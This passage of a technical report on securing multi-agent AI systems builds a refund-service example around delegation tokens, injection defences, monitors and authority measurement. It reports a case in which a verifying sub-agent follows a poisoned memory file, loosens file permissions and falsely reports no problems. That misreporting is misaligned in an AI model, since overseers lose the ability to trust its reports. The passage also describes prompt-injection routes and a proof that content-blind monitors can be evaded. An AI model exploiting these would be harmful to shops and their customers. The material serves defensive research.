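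Every service that verifies a macaroon needs K and could therefore create macaroons itself, as *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) notes. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures, so a service can verify a token without being able to make one. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a similar token in a format that many login systems already use. The token limits which tools an agent may call and which values it may send.

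Narrowing tokens have a drawback for a spawn-only orchestrator because anyone who can narrow a plain macaroon can also use it. An orchestrator with a 200-dollar refund macaroon can make refunds itself, however narrow the copies it hands out. The issuer could prevent this by adding a condition that only a program with a payer's identity may present the token. The orchestrator could then fill in the order and the amount and pass the token on, but not use it. This would avoid a request to the issuer for every refund, but the order would no longer be checked before the payer starts, so the payment service would have to check it. For a shop that needs an outside check on each refund anyway, direct issue is simpler.

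### What frameworks and standards leave out

Common agent frameworks do not provide such an issuer. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes and ask whether the agent could still exceed the authority it received. They derive eight requirements from this assumption and rate nine existing standards against them. The table gives their ratings for the four standards described above.

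| Requirement | Token exchange | DPoP | Macaroons | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person's grant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delegation can only narrow | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Credential works for one program only | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Short lifetime | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Automatic replacement of keys | No | No | No | No |
| Prompt revocation | No | No | Partly | Partly |
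| Complete, tamper-evident log | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Decisions made outside the model | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the nine standards, only SPIFFE directly provides automatic key replacement, and none meets all eight requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi found no common profile that combines narrowing, binding to one program, a short lifetime and outside enforcement at each handoff.

They also examined four ways of building agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorization specification. The first three meet none of the requirements by default. The MCP specification restricts each token to one server and calls for short-lived tokens, but it has no way to narrow permissions between agents. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and their two tables are inconsistent on whether MCP partly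 covers key replacement, revocation and logging. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose.

Many deployments also fall short of existing standards. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered their tools without authentication. All 119 servers that the surveyors tested for OAuth, the common system for granting one program limited access to another, had at least one flaw.

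Many proposals aim to fill the gaps, but most are at an early stage. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and a draft expires after about six months unless somebody renews it. When a working group adopts a draft, it agrees to develop it, but the draft is not yet a standard. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation, and reports that the OAuth working group added agents acting for users to its official scope in June 2026.

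Two working-group documents describe mechanisms that an issuer could use. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists Transaction Tokens, which keep the details of one transaction unchanged as it passes between services, so a thief could not reuse a token with a larger amount. The IESG (2026), the IETF's steering group, invited final comments on a draft about identity chaining, which carries identity between organisations.

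Among the individual drafts, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to write such a chain in several kinds of token. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) combines human consent with key-bound tokens that an agent narrows through token exchange.

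| Draft | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by the IETF's WIMSE working group and replaced by a working-group draft |
| Identity chaining | Working-group draft, approved for publication according to Sweeney |
| Transaction Tokens | Working-group draft, version 08 dated March |
| Sweeney | Individual draft, expires 29 January 2027 |
| Kumar | Individual draft, expires 3 March 2027 |
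| *Agent Delegation Chain* | Individual draft, dated September |
| Niyikiza | Individual draft, expires 17 December |
| Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft, expires 17 December |
| Liu and colleagues | Individual draft, expires 8 December |
| McGuinness | Individual draft, April version expired 1 November |

Builders who need credentials now can rely on RFC 8693 and RFC 9449, which are finished, but they have to write the issuer's rules for delegation between agents themselves.

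### How far credentials contain a hijacked agent

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker of this kind in about 160 lines of Python. It gives each sub-agent a short-lived, narrowed token that works only with that sub-agent's identity, and it checks every tool call without calling a model. For comparison, they wrote a default system in which all agents share one broad bearer token and the model's output determines what is allowed. They tried four attacks: misusing an agent's legitimate power, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions and taking over a sub-agent. All four succeeded against the default system and failed against the broker.

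In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 under the default system and an average of 1.5 under the broker. Both figures follow largely from the design, since the default system passes on every permission while the broker grants only what the task needs. Adding services to the company increases the number of actions available to a compromised sub-agent under the default system, but not under the broker.

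The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. A stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so the scheme depends on how reliably programs are identified. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, excluding network delays. The tests did not involve a language model, and the researchers have not released the code. The claim that the broker blocks misuse of legitimate power is too broad, because the broker only checks whether a call matches the grant. A payer with a grant for 80 dollars on order 5120 can still pay a customer who lied about the kettle.

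*Bounded Agents* deals with harm from several permitted actions in sequence. An agent that may read confidential files and may send email can combine the two to leak a file. Software outside the model checks each action against six conditions:

- The actor has a verified place in the chain from the user.
- The action is within the actor's permissions and ceilings, and does not complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions.
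- The request belongs to the current task and policy version.
- A high-impact action has a single-use approval.
- The log is available.
- The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

On InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prepared attacks, the second condition stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, while the undefended baseline stopped none. It was much weaker against attacks that need only one harmful action, 60.4% of which still succeeded. Stopping all the data theft also depended on a complete list of forbidden combinations, and with one pair missing, 39.9% of those attacks succeeded.

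A second test used AgentDojo, in which agents do simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work. The test harness inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, so the outcome did not depend on whether the model resisted. The checks cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100%, depending on the field, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as planting calendar entries.

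The protection also stopped some legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when the test simulated a person granting approvals, and 13.9 points fewer when it refused them. In banking, completion fell from 68.8% to 58.8% with approvals granted and to 50.0% with approvals refused. Progent, a rival system with hand-written rules for each tool, also allowed no successful attacks in a matched comparison and preserved about as much legitimate work, so the comparison does not show that combination rules are better than carefully written tool rules.

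The approval rule matters most for the refund service. *Bounded Agents* does not generally check the values in a tool call, but an approval contains a hash of the exact action, target and values, so an approval to refund 80 dollars on order 5120 is invalid for a refund of 200 dollars. The combination rules would help less, because the service has to both read customer records and send email. They also cover only one session, and the configuration above starts a new one for every customer message.

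### Leaks to a permitted recipient

*DelegateGuard* also checks actions outside the model, but it tracks labelled data. A trusted component called an adapter turns the user's task into an initial grant. Data sources attach labels such as "confidential contract", and each later action must fit the grant's holder, purpose, labels, operations and destinations.

The test covered five office workflows with 45 attacks and 45 harmless counterparts. *DelegateGuard* blocked every attack and allowed every harmless action, but each attack broke a written rule, so the result mainly confirms that the program follows its specification. When two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, read planted instructions, they attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases respectively, and *DelegateGuard* blocked every attempt.

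In a longer test, Qwen agents exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal. Secrets leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without protection and in 9 of 45 with *DelegateGuard*. All nine leaks were in code review, where an agent has to post a comment that outsiders can read.

A further set of 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's permissions, compared several defences.

| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Harmless actions blocked, out of 5 |
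|---|---:|---:|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Rules on where labelled data may go | 3 | 0 |
| Search of outgoing text for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| *DelegateGuard* | 3 | 0 |

*DelegateGuard* did no better than a simple list on leaks alone. But it blocked all ten of the other cases, which the list allowed, where an agent acted after cancellation or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

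The three remaining leaks illustrate a limit that *DelegateGuard*'s designers prove for all monitors of this type. Let the monitor's decision be

D(h, p, o, L, s, c)

where h is the holder, p the purpose, o the operation, L the declared labels, s the destination and c the chain of grants. The content and length of the message do not appear. Suppose that outsiders can read what arrives at s, and that the monitor permits some harmless message m to go there. Replace m with a secret message m′ and leave everything else the same. All six inputs to D are unchanged, so the monitor must permit m′ too, and an outsider can read the secret.

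The mailer is in this position because it has to write to the customer who contacted the shop, who may be the attacker. If an injected mailer added ten thousand other customers' addresses to its email, the monitor would make the same decision as it would for an ordinary apology.

The proof shows that such a leak is possible, but not that it is likely. Its claim that *any* secret can escape also depends on *DelegateGuard*'s assumption that a compromised agent can declare false labels in these attacks. If trusted software tracked the labels reliably, the monitor could stop data whose label is not permitted at its destination, and only secrets with a permitted label could escape.

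Stopping the remaining leaks requires examining or restricting the content. Searching the text for secrets prevented every leak but also blocked four of the five harmless actions, because legitimate replies often contain protected data. *DelegateGuard* recommends combining permission checks with content checks for destinations that outsiders can see, but does not test the combination. The proof does not apply to the payer's credential because the payment service reads the order number and the amount, which are the request's entire content.

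A mistake in the first grant can undo the protection. When the researchers added one convenient outside address to it, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded, even though the monitor had not changed. The shop therefore has to review the issuer's policy as carefully as its code.

### Reused keys, long lifetimes and late revocation

Binding a token to a private key achieves little if several agents share the key. If every payer used the same one, a compromised payer could use a credential intended for another, and no one could tell from the log which of them acted. Sweeney's draft has each agent create a key pair when it starts and recommends a new pair for every session. The refund server should likewise create a new key pair for each payer and delete the private key when the payer finishes.

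A long lifetime gives an attacker more time to use a stolen credential. Sweeney allows at most an hour and recommends 15 minutes. Even 15 minutes is longer than a single refund needs. If the credential were reusable and the payment service did not check for earlier refunds, a payer that sent a request every two seconds could make 450 refunds of 80 dollars in that time, totaling 36,000 dollars. Making the credential single-use prevents this better than shortening its lifetime. A short lifetime does not interrupt a slow refund if the payment service checks the expiry only when the request arrives.

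When a token works at several services, any service that receives it can use it at the others. Suppose the shop issued one bearer token for both order lookups and refunds. Every lookup would give the order service a token that also works at the payment service, so anyone who broke into the order service could issue refunds. Naming a single service in the credential prevents this. Kasselman and colleagues also warn against letting a tool forward an agent's token to the services behind it. The tool should exchange the token for a new one that only the next service accepts.

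Revocation is harder because it has to reach agents that are already running. Suppose the shop's staff notice an injection and cancel the orchestrator's task while a payer is waiting to send its request. *DelegateGuard* checks the whole chain of grants at every action, so the monitor refuses the payer's request if any grant above the payer's is no longer valid, even if the payer's own grant looks active.

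With role grants, this would not happen automatically, because the payer's grant is not below the orchestrator's. The issuer has to record separately which orchestrator requested each payer and cancel those payers' credentials too.

The payment service also has to learn of the cancellation. A service can verify tokens like Niyikiza's offline, so they keep working when the issuer is unavailable, but the service may not know that the issuer has revoked one. Sweeney sends every use through the delegation server, so a revocation takes effect at once, but an outage of that server stops all work. As a middle course, Kasselman and colleagues suggest that services subscribe to security notices and stop using any stored approval that a notice cancels. For refunds, the payment service can ask the issuer before each payment, since one extra request takes little time compared with a model call. In a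 system that relies on notices, the two-minute expiry limits how long a cancelled payer can act if a notice fails to arrive. Neither method can recall a refund that the payment service has already sent.

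## Passing tasks and results between orchestrator and sub-agents

Even when a payer has its own tool, role and credential, it takes its task from the orchestrator, which decides what to do next based on its sub-agents' reports. An attack can therefore travel in either direction without any agent exceeding its permissions. If the orchestrator copies part of a customer's message into the payer's task, the payer's model reads any instructions planted in that text while it has a working refund tool. A reader misled by planted text in an order note might also report that a manager has approved a full refund, and the orchestrator might then start a payer.

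A run from TrustFork, the benchmark introduced in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, shows how a false report does damage. A user asked for one script to become read-only, and a sub-agent made the change correctly. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify the work, instead followed a poisoned memory file. It gave every user on the machine permission to edit a configuration file, then reported that it had found no problems. The orchestrator relied on this report and had no access to the files to check it, so the configuration file stayed editable by everyone. A spawn-only orchestrator cannot inspect files either, so the form and content of messages matter more than in a system where one agent does everything.

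### Message formats, from loose to strict

| Format | Example in the refund service | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Please refund this customer for the lamp" | Anything the payer's tools and credential allow |
| Fixed fields | Order 4417, 60 dollars, arrived broken | The values in the fields |
| Choice from a short list | Refund, no refund or ask a person | Which choice the recipient gets |
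| Hash of a file | The fingerprint of an approved list of refunds | Nothing in the file after approval |

Orchestrators and sub-agents commonly pass both tasks and results as free text. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), the parent's instructions arrive as the sub-agent's user message, which normally contains requests from the person the model works for. The general-purpose sub-agent can read and write any file and run shell commands, and it has a standing prompt to complete whatever task the message describes. Another model call then reduces the sub-agent's output to a bare answer, such as a number or a name. This does not make the result safe, because the model in that call reads the same untrusted output and may return any value.

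Fixed fields help only if each field limits what it can contain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical format with fields for the sender, the receiver, one of eight message types and the content. Software can route such messages reliably, but the content is still free text. The sample code pastes it into the next model's prompt, below a line naming the sender. An attacker who controls the content could therefore add a line that looks like the start of a new message from the orchestrator.

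L3M, the Amazon harness, prevents this forgery. The host software records each message's sender and time, and stores the message as a single line so that part of it cannot pass for another message. By default, two sub-agents of the same parent cannot write to each other. But the body of a message is still text, and a misled model can put anything in it.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent that reads untrusted data send the agent that acts only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these is meant to hold a sentence, so a planted instruction cannot get through. In the paper's shopping example, a model reads each customer review and returns two whole numbers, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant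 it is. No attacks succeeded in the paper's three case studies, which covered shopping, scheduling and fixing software bugs.

Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists, because an attacker could encode text in a long series of numbers. Even a single unbounded integer could encode text, so every number needs a range. Their guarantee does not cover false values in the correct form, so a dishonest reviewer can still write praise that earns a product 10 out of 10.

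The refund orchestrator fills in a form with fixed fields when it asks the issuer for a payer, but the Claude Code configuration above also lets it write a free-text task for the payer. The refund server should therefore take the order and amount from the credential and ignore any other figures the payer's model supplies.

A hash is useful when content is too long for a form but has to arrive unchanged. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and any edit to the file changes it. Suppose a person approves a file of 40 refunds and the shop's software sends the file's hash to the payer's refund server. If anyone adds a 41st refund, the hash no longer matches and the server refuses the file. The file's name alone would not protect against this, because someone could replace the contents after the approval. In the OpenClaw test described earlier, a sub-agent overwrote a file just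 as the main agent recorded it as verified, and comparing hashes would have revealed the change.

### A reader that can return only three words

Eisenach and colleagues use a short list to protect an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. The sorting agent needs to know what a report contains but should not read it. L3M handles this in five steps:

1. The sorting agent calls a small program that the harness has already checked.
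2. The program fetches the page and starts a new sub-agent with no network access and no access to the project.
3. It gives the sub-agent the page and one question, such as whether the page reports a new fault in a particular component.
4. It accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as a reply. If the sub-agent writes anything else, fails or runs out of time, the program returns "unclear".
5. The harness discards the sub-agent, and the sorting agent receives the one word.

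A planted instruction may take over the sub-agent completely, but the sub-agent has no permissions worth misusing and can pass on only one of three words.

Information theory puts a number on this limit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits. Each call to the reader therefore lets the page send at most

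log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

to the sorting agent. Ten calls carry at most about 16 bits, since they have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of answers. Two letters of ordinary computer text take up the same 16 bits, so an attacker could not spell out an instruction this way.

The calculation assumes that the sorting agent learns only the word, and nothing from the timing of a call or the way it fails. Returning "unclear" for every failure hides how the call failed. But if the sorting agent can also tell whether a reply came quickly or slowly, a hijacked sub-agent could choose among six outcomes, and the limit would rise to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits per call. Eisenach and colleagues exclude such side channels from the attacks L3M defends against.

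Limiting an answer to a few bits restricts how far a page can steer the agent, but it does not make the answer correct. A wrong answer can still do great harm if the question is important. For example, if "yes" leads straight to a refund, an attacker needs only that one word.

The sorting agent also has to use the program. The program gets its network access from the sorting agent's own grant, so the agent could fetch the page itself and read the planted instruction, which L3M does not prevent.

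The refund service can avoid the problem by keeping the customer's message away from the orchestrator. Before starting the orchestrator, the shop's software would give the message to a classifier, a sub-agent with no tools. The classifier would return "arrived broken", "never arrived", "wrong item" or "something else", which is at most two bits of information. The orchestrator would receive only this answer and the customer's account number, which the software takes from the login. Messages marked "something else" would go to a person. But the orchestrator would no longer receive a customer's request for a replacement lamp instead of a refund.

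### Building a program without running it

When an agent builds software, it turns text into a program that a computer can run. An agent that can both write and run a program can execute whatever an injection makes it write. L3M's optional pattern divides the work into three stages and gives them to two agents:

| Stage | Agent | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Builder | The network and the public list of required packages, but not the project's source code |
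| Build | Builder | The source code, which it can read but not change during this stage, and no network |
| Run | Runner | The finished program, which it cannot change, and one new output folder, with no network |

The parent identifies the finished program to the runner by its hash. A builder taken over by an injection can write harmful code but has no permission to run it, and a runner taken over the same way can use only the exact program it received.

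The hash does not show whether the program is safe. If the parent passes the program on without checking it, the runner will execute any harmful code the builder produced, and only the runner's restrictions will limit the damage. Build scripts and compiler plug-ins can also run code before the handoff, so the build stage needs its own sandbox.

L3M offers a stricter arrangement for files of build commands, in which a person has to approve the file. L3M stores a hash of the file and of the scripts it calls, and any edit cancels the approval. The agent's model cannot add options when it runs the approved commands.

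### Limiting what a private agent can reveal

L3M protects against information leaking out by separating a private agent, which can read a project's source code, from a public researcher, which can only search selected sites. The two communicate only by mail. For example, the private agent might ask for recent work on a mathematical method and receive a summary.

Let S be the source code, M all the messages the private agent sends, E everything the researcher sends to the outside world, and Z the information that is already public. If M always has a fixed length of k bytes, then

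I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

The left-hand term is how much the researcher's traffic reveals about the code to someone who already knows the public information. The researcher learns about the code only from M, so its traffic cannot reveal more than M does. M cannot reveal more than the information it contains, written H(M | Z), and k bytes contain at most 8k bits. The limit therefore stays the same however many searches the researcher makes.

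For example, a single 64-byte message can reveal at most 512 bits, which is far too little for a large body of code but more than enough for a 256-bit encryption key. The length k covers the whole exchange, so ten such messages could reveal up to 5,120 bits.

The bound holds only if the message length is fixed, because otherwise the private agent could signal something by sending a longer or shorter message. The number and timing of messages, shared files and anything else the researcher can observe must also either count as part of M or be outside the private agent's influence. L3M's permissions create the split but do not prove that these conditions hold, and L3M does not yet enforce a limit on k.

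The researcher's summary is free text, so it can carry a planted instruction back to the private agent. A hijacked private agent could damage the project's files or fill its next message with source code. The bound would still limit how much code leaked, because it doesn't depend on why the private agent wrote what it did.

Eisenach and colleagues also propose a more restricted exchange, which L3M does not implement. The private agent sends a short opening question, the researcher returns a numbered list of options, and the private agent replies with the number of its choice. A choice from 256 options carries at most 8 bits, however much private material the agent read before choosing. The researcher must be able to understand the options without further help, and the opening question still counts towards the total.

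### Planning without reading untrusted data

CaMeL, an earlier design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern. A planning model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls.

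In the refund service, the planning model would receive the shop's standing instructions but not the customer's message. It might write this program:

```python
order = ask_quarantined(message, "Which order is this about?")
broken = ask_quarantined(message, "Did the item arrive broken?")

if broken:
    refund(order, price_of(order))
```

Planted text could change the answer stored in `order` or `broken`, but it could not add a line that emails the customer list to an attacker, because the planning model finished the program without seeing the message. CaMeL separates planning from reading. This differs from separating delegation from execution because the planning model still determines which tool calls are possible.

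The interpreter also labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels before every tool call. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model takes an address from an untrusted email, and the address keeps its "untrusted" label when the program puts it into a new message. A rule can then accept an untrusted recipient but reject an untrusted subject line or body. In the refund service, a rule could refuse any order number taken from a message unless the order belongs to the sender.

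*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only if the quarantined model controls no part of the plan. The design therefore cannot handle a task whose steps appear only in untrusted material, such as following the return instructions on a supplier's website. An attacker can also do harm by changing a value without changing the plan, unless suitable rules govern the data.

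Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

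The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans, because neither planning model saw the database's contents. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into the notification agent's task. CaMeL treats an agent's task as trusted, so the notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to its plan. The system sent the summary to Julie and the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

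Protecting each agent separately still stopped some attacks. In another setup, text planted in public data was meant to make a database agent open a private database. The attack failed in all five trials because the text never reached the agent's planning model.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The orchestrator could tell the notification agent to "send this summary to Julie" and attach the summary as a value that the agent's planning model cannot read. On MultiAgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks extended to several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed somewhat fewer tasks. CaMeL on each agent had already stopped nearly every attack on the benchmark, so the Slack example is better evidence for the separate data channel than these averages.

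Multi-CaMeL doesn't stop planted text from influencing a choice that is already in the plan. In the program above, a false "yes" to the question about breakage would still lead to a refund.

### Whose answer the orchestrator follows

When sub-agents disagree, the orchestrator has to decide which one to believe. TrustFork tests whether the orchestrator relies on the evidence or on the names attached to the answers. Its 1,890 tasks consist of 30 situations with 63 variations each. In every task, an orchestrator works with four sub-agents, three of which serve the user. The fourth has a private goal that makes it ignore risks, follow an attack or seek more control.

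The orchestrator may also see a label for each sub-agent. Depending on the task, the label gives the model's name, its tier (top or cheaper), or whether it comes from the orchestrator's own model family. The labels are true in some tasks, false in others and hidden in the rest. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* reports 27,826 valid runs from 16 systems, which combine eight orchestrator models with three harnesses.

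Its headline result is that, when some evidence contradicted the risky answer, orchestrators still acted on it in 72.0% of runs on average. A run counts if the orchestrator adopted the risky answer or let it determine what the system did. The average gives equal weight to each of the 16 systems, whose rates ranged from 48.0% to 100.0%.

The 72.0% combines runs with true, false and hidden labels, so it does not measure how often false labels mislead an orchestrator. It does not measure harm either, since Kimi-K2.6 had a rate of 100.0% but one of the lowest harm scores, 13.6 out of 100. The paper counts only 760 failures in which a sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction, so the rate does not describe most runs. A language model judged the runs and agreed with human experts on this measure in 92.7% of a sample of 96.

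Other comparisons test the effect of the labels more directly. The orchestrator obtained the risky answer in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The share of tasks in which that answer determined what the system did rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the paper's side-by-side examples, the labeled models changed along with the labels, so some of the difference may come from the models.

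Consulting all four sub-agents cut the rate at which orchestrators adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but it lowered by only five percentage points the share of tasks in which the risk spread. When one answer recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Timing mattered more than the number of sub-agents consulted. When all four answered and contradicting evidence arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it changed course afterwards. A refund service should therefore compare conflicting reports before it starts a payer.

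The researchers tested three defences with one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, although the harm score rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Requiring a check before each file change helped in two harnesses but mostly made results worse in OpenClaw, where safer answers often failed to reach the orchestrator. Proving that the labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three harnesses.

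The credentials described earlier can show that a report came from a particular reader, but not that the report is true. The issuer and the payment service need to know which agent is making a request, but given that last result, the orchestrator's model may do better without seeing which brand of model wrote each answer.

### Limiting inherited memory

A sub-agent may also receive its parent's memory, such as earlier conversation, notes and standing instructions. Restricting the task message achieves little if the customer's original message arrives this way. In tests on OpenClaw, Cai and colleagues found that planted rules passed from parent to child. They distinguish three settings, in which the child inherits all of the parent's memory, a part the parent selects, or none.

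The right setting for a payer is "none", because the refund form contains everything it needs. The Claude Code configuration forbids forks, so the orchestrator can't start a payer with a copy of the whole conversation.

Some sub-agents do need background information. For these, Cai and colleagues propose dividing the parent's memory into pieces labelled by level, such as public, task-local or privileged. Each role has a clearance, and the framework copies only the pieces that the clearance covers. In their OpenClaw test, the rule about the word "popcorn" would have been task-local to the main agent, so the joke-telling sub-agent would not have received it.

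The scheme depends on accurate labels, and Cai and colleagues leave the labelling to future work. Their labels describe how sensitive information is, not how trustworthy. A planted instruction on a public web page could carry the label "public" and pass to every sub-agent. A framework would need a separate label for untrusted material, as CaMeL has.

Memory can also become outdated after a sub-agent starts. Suppose the orchestrator passes on a customer's message and the shop's software later finds a planted instruction in it. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log where the orchestrator records each update or withdrawal and entries cannot be removed. Before using a piece of memory, the sub-agent checks whether the orchestrator has withdrawn it since the sub-agent started.

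If the child's model is responsible for this check, it may skip it. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest a stronger version in which the framework checks the log before saving any change and rejects work based on outdated information. They argue that both the memory labels and the log would have stopped their attacks, but report no tests of either. The log also works only after someone notices the problem, and withdrawing a message may not remove a summary that the child has already written in its own words. A shop that starts a new reader for each customer message and discards it afterwards at least keeps such a summary from influencing the reader's work on later orders.

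## Testing whether the separation holds

The refund service now has a tool list for each agent, a credential for each refund and a restricted form for each task. A mistake in any of them could let the orchestrator issue refunds again while the configuration files still look correct. AuthorityLens, a method that Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, measures what the agents and people in a system can bring about, whatever their roles or permission modes are called.

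### Counting who has to take part

AuthorityLens begins with a declared list of outcomes, which are results such as money arriving in a customer's account. Requesting and approving a payment may both contribute to that result, but neither counts as an outcome. Each outcome has a fixed starting state and a test for completion. For example, a deployment isn't complete until the running program has changed, even if its source code already has.

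For each outcome, the evaluator looks for minimal groups of principals. A group is minimal if its members can bring about the outcome together but could not if any one of them dropped out. An outcome can have several minimal groups. If the orchestrator and the payer can each issue a refund alone, each is a minimal group of one. The pair is not a minimal group, because either member can issue the refund without the other.

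Only people and agents count as principals. The harness, the issuer and the payment service follow fixed rules, so AuthorityLens treats them as part of the configuration. The evaluator also has to consider every state the configuration allows. For example, when a refund session begins, only the orchestrator agent is running, but it can start a payer a moment later.

Three measures summarize the results:

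v = reachable outcomes ÷ all outcomes on the list

m̄ = average size of the smallest group, taken over the reachable outcomes

a(p) = (1/n) × Σ 1/d(p, x)

In the last formula, a(p) is the score of principal p, n is the number of outcomes on the list, and the sum runs over every outcome x. The term d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal group for x that includes p. If no minimal group for x includes p, x adds nothing to the score.

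A principal therefore scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner and 1/3 if it needs two. The scores of different principals don't have to add up to 1. If the shop gives a second agent the power to issue refunds alone, the first agent's score stays at 1 and the second agent also scores 1.

### The refund service in numbers

Take four outcomes: reading an order, issuing a refund, sending an email and editing a sub-agent's definition. Suppose first that the orchestrator has the tools for all four. It can bring about each one alone, so

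v = 4/4 = 1

m̄ = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1

orchestrator's score = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1

Now suppose that the orchestrator can only spawn, and that no agent can edit definitions. The order, payment and email services each require two things before they act. One is the sub-agent's credential. The other is a task record, which is the issuer's entry showing that the orchestrator asked for this particular job. Each of the three reachable outcomes then needs the orchestrator and one sub-agent:

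v = 3/4 = 0.75

m̄ = (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2

orchestrator's score = (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/4 = 0.375

Suppose next that the engineers forgot to remove a shell from the orchestrator, and that a payment key on the same machine lets it issue refunds without a payer. If the shell gives it no other new power, then

m̄ = (2 + 1 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.67

orchestrator's score = (1/2 + 1 + 1/2 + 0)/4 = 0.5

The value of v stays at 0.75 because the system can't do anything new. The payer's score falls from 0.125 to 0, even though its tools haven't changed, because no refund depends on it any more.

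The two-key arrangement also breaks if the payer can act without a task record. AuthorityLens treats starting a sub-agent as preparation, so a parent belongs to the group only if the outcome itself requires an action or a fresh decision from it. Permissions that already exist are part of the starting state. A payer with a permanent refund key can therefore issue refunds alone, even though an orchestrator started it:

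m̄ = (2 + 1 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.67

orchestrator's score = (1/2 + 0 + 1/2 + 0)/4 = 0.25

payer's score = (0 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25

| Arrangement | v | m̄ | Orchestrator's score | Payer's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Orchestrator has every tool, and the payer can also refund alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Services require a task record and a credential | 0.75 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| The same, but a leftover shell lets the orchestrator refund alone | 0.75 | 1.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
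| The same, but the payer needs no task record and there is no shell | 0.75 | 1.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The leftover shell and the missing task record give the same v and m̄, so engineers need the individual scores to tell which agent can act alone. If none of the three services required a task record, m̄ would fall to 1 and the orchestrator's score to 0. Even with a score of 0, the orchestrator would decide which payers to start and what to tell them, an influence that AuthorityLens does not count.

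The credential for the 80-dollar kettle refund meets the two-key condition because the issuer creates it only after the orchestrator's request, and it works only for that order and amount. The evaluator has to start the test before that request, because a payer that already has a valid credential can finish the refund alone.

The choice of outcomes also affects which differences the scores show. With "issuing a refund" as a single outcome, a payer that checks the price and a payer that pays any amount get the same score. The engineers can add a fifth outcome, refunding more than the order cost. If the orchestrator and a payer can do this together, v is 4/5 = 0.8. If the issuer blocks it, v falls to 3/5 = 0.6, while m̄ is 2 in both cases. The lower v is better because the shop never wants the missing outcome. It is better to keep separate lists of wanted and forbidden outcomes, and to aim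 for a v of 1 on the wanted list and 0 on the forbidden one.

### What the method found in three products

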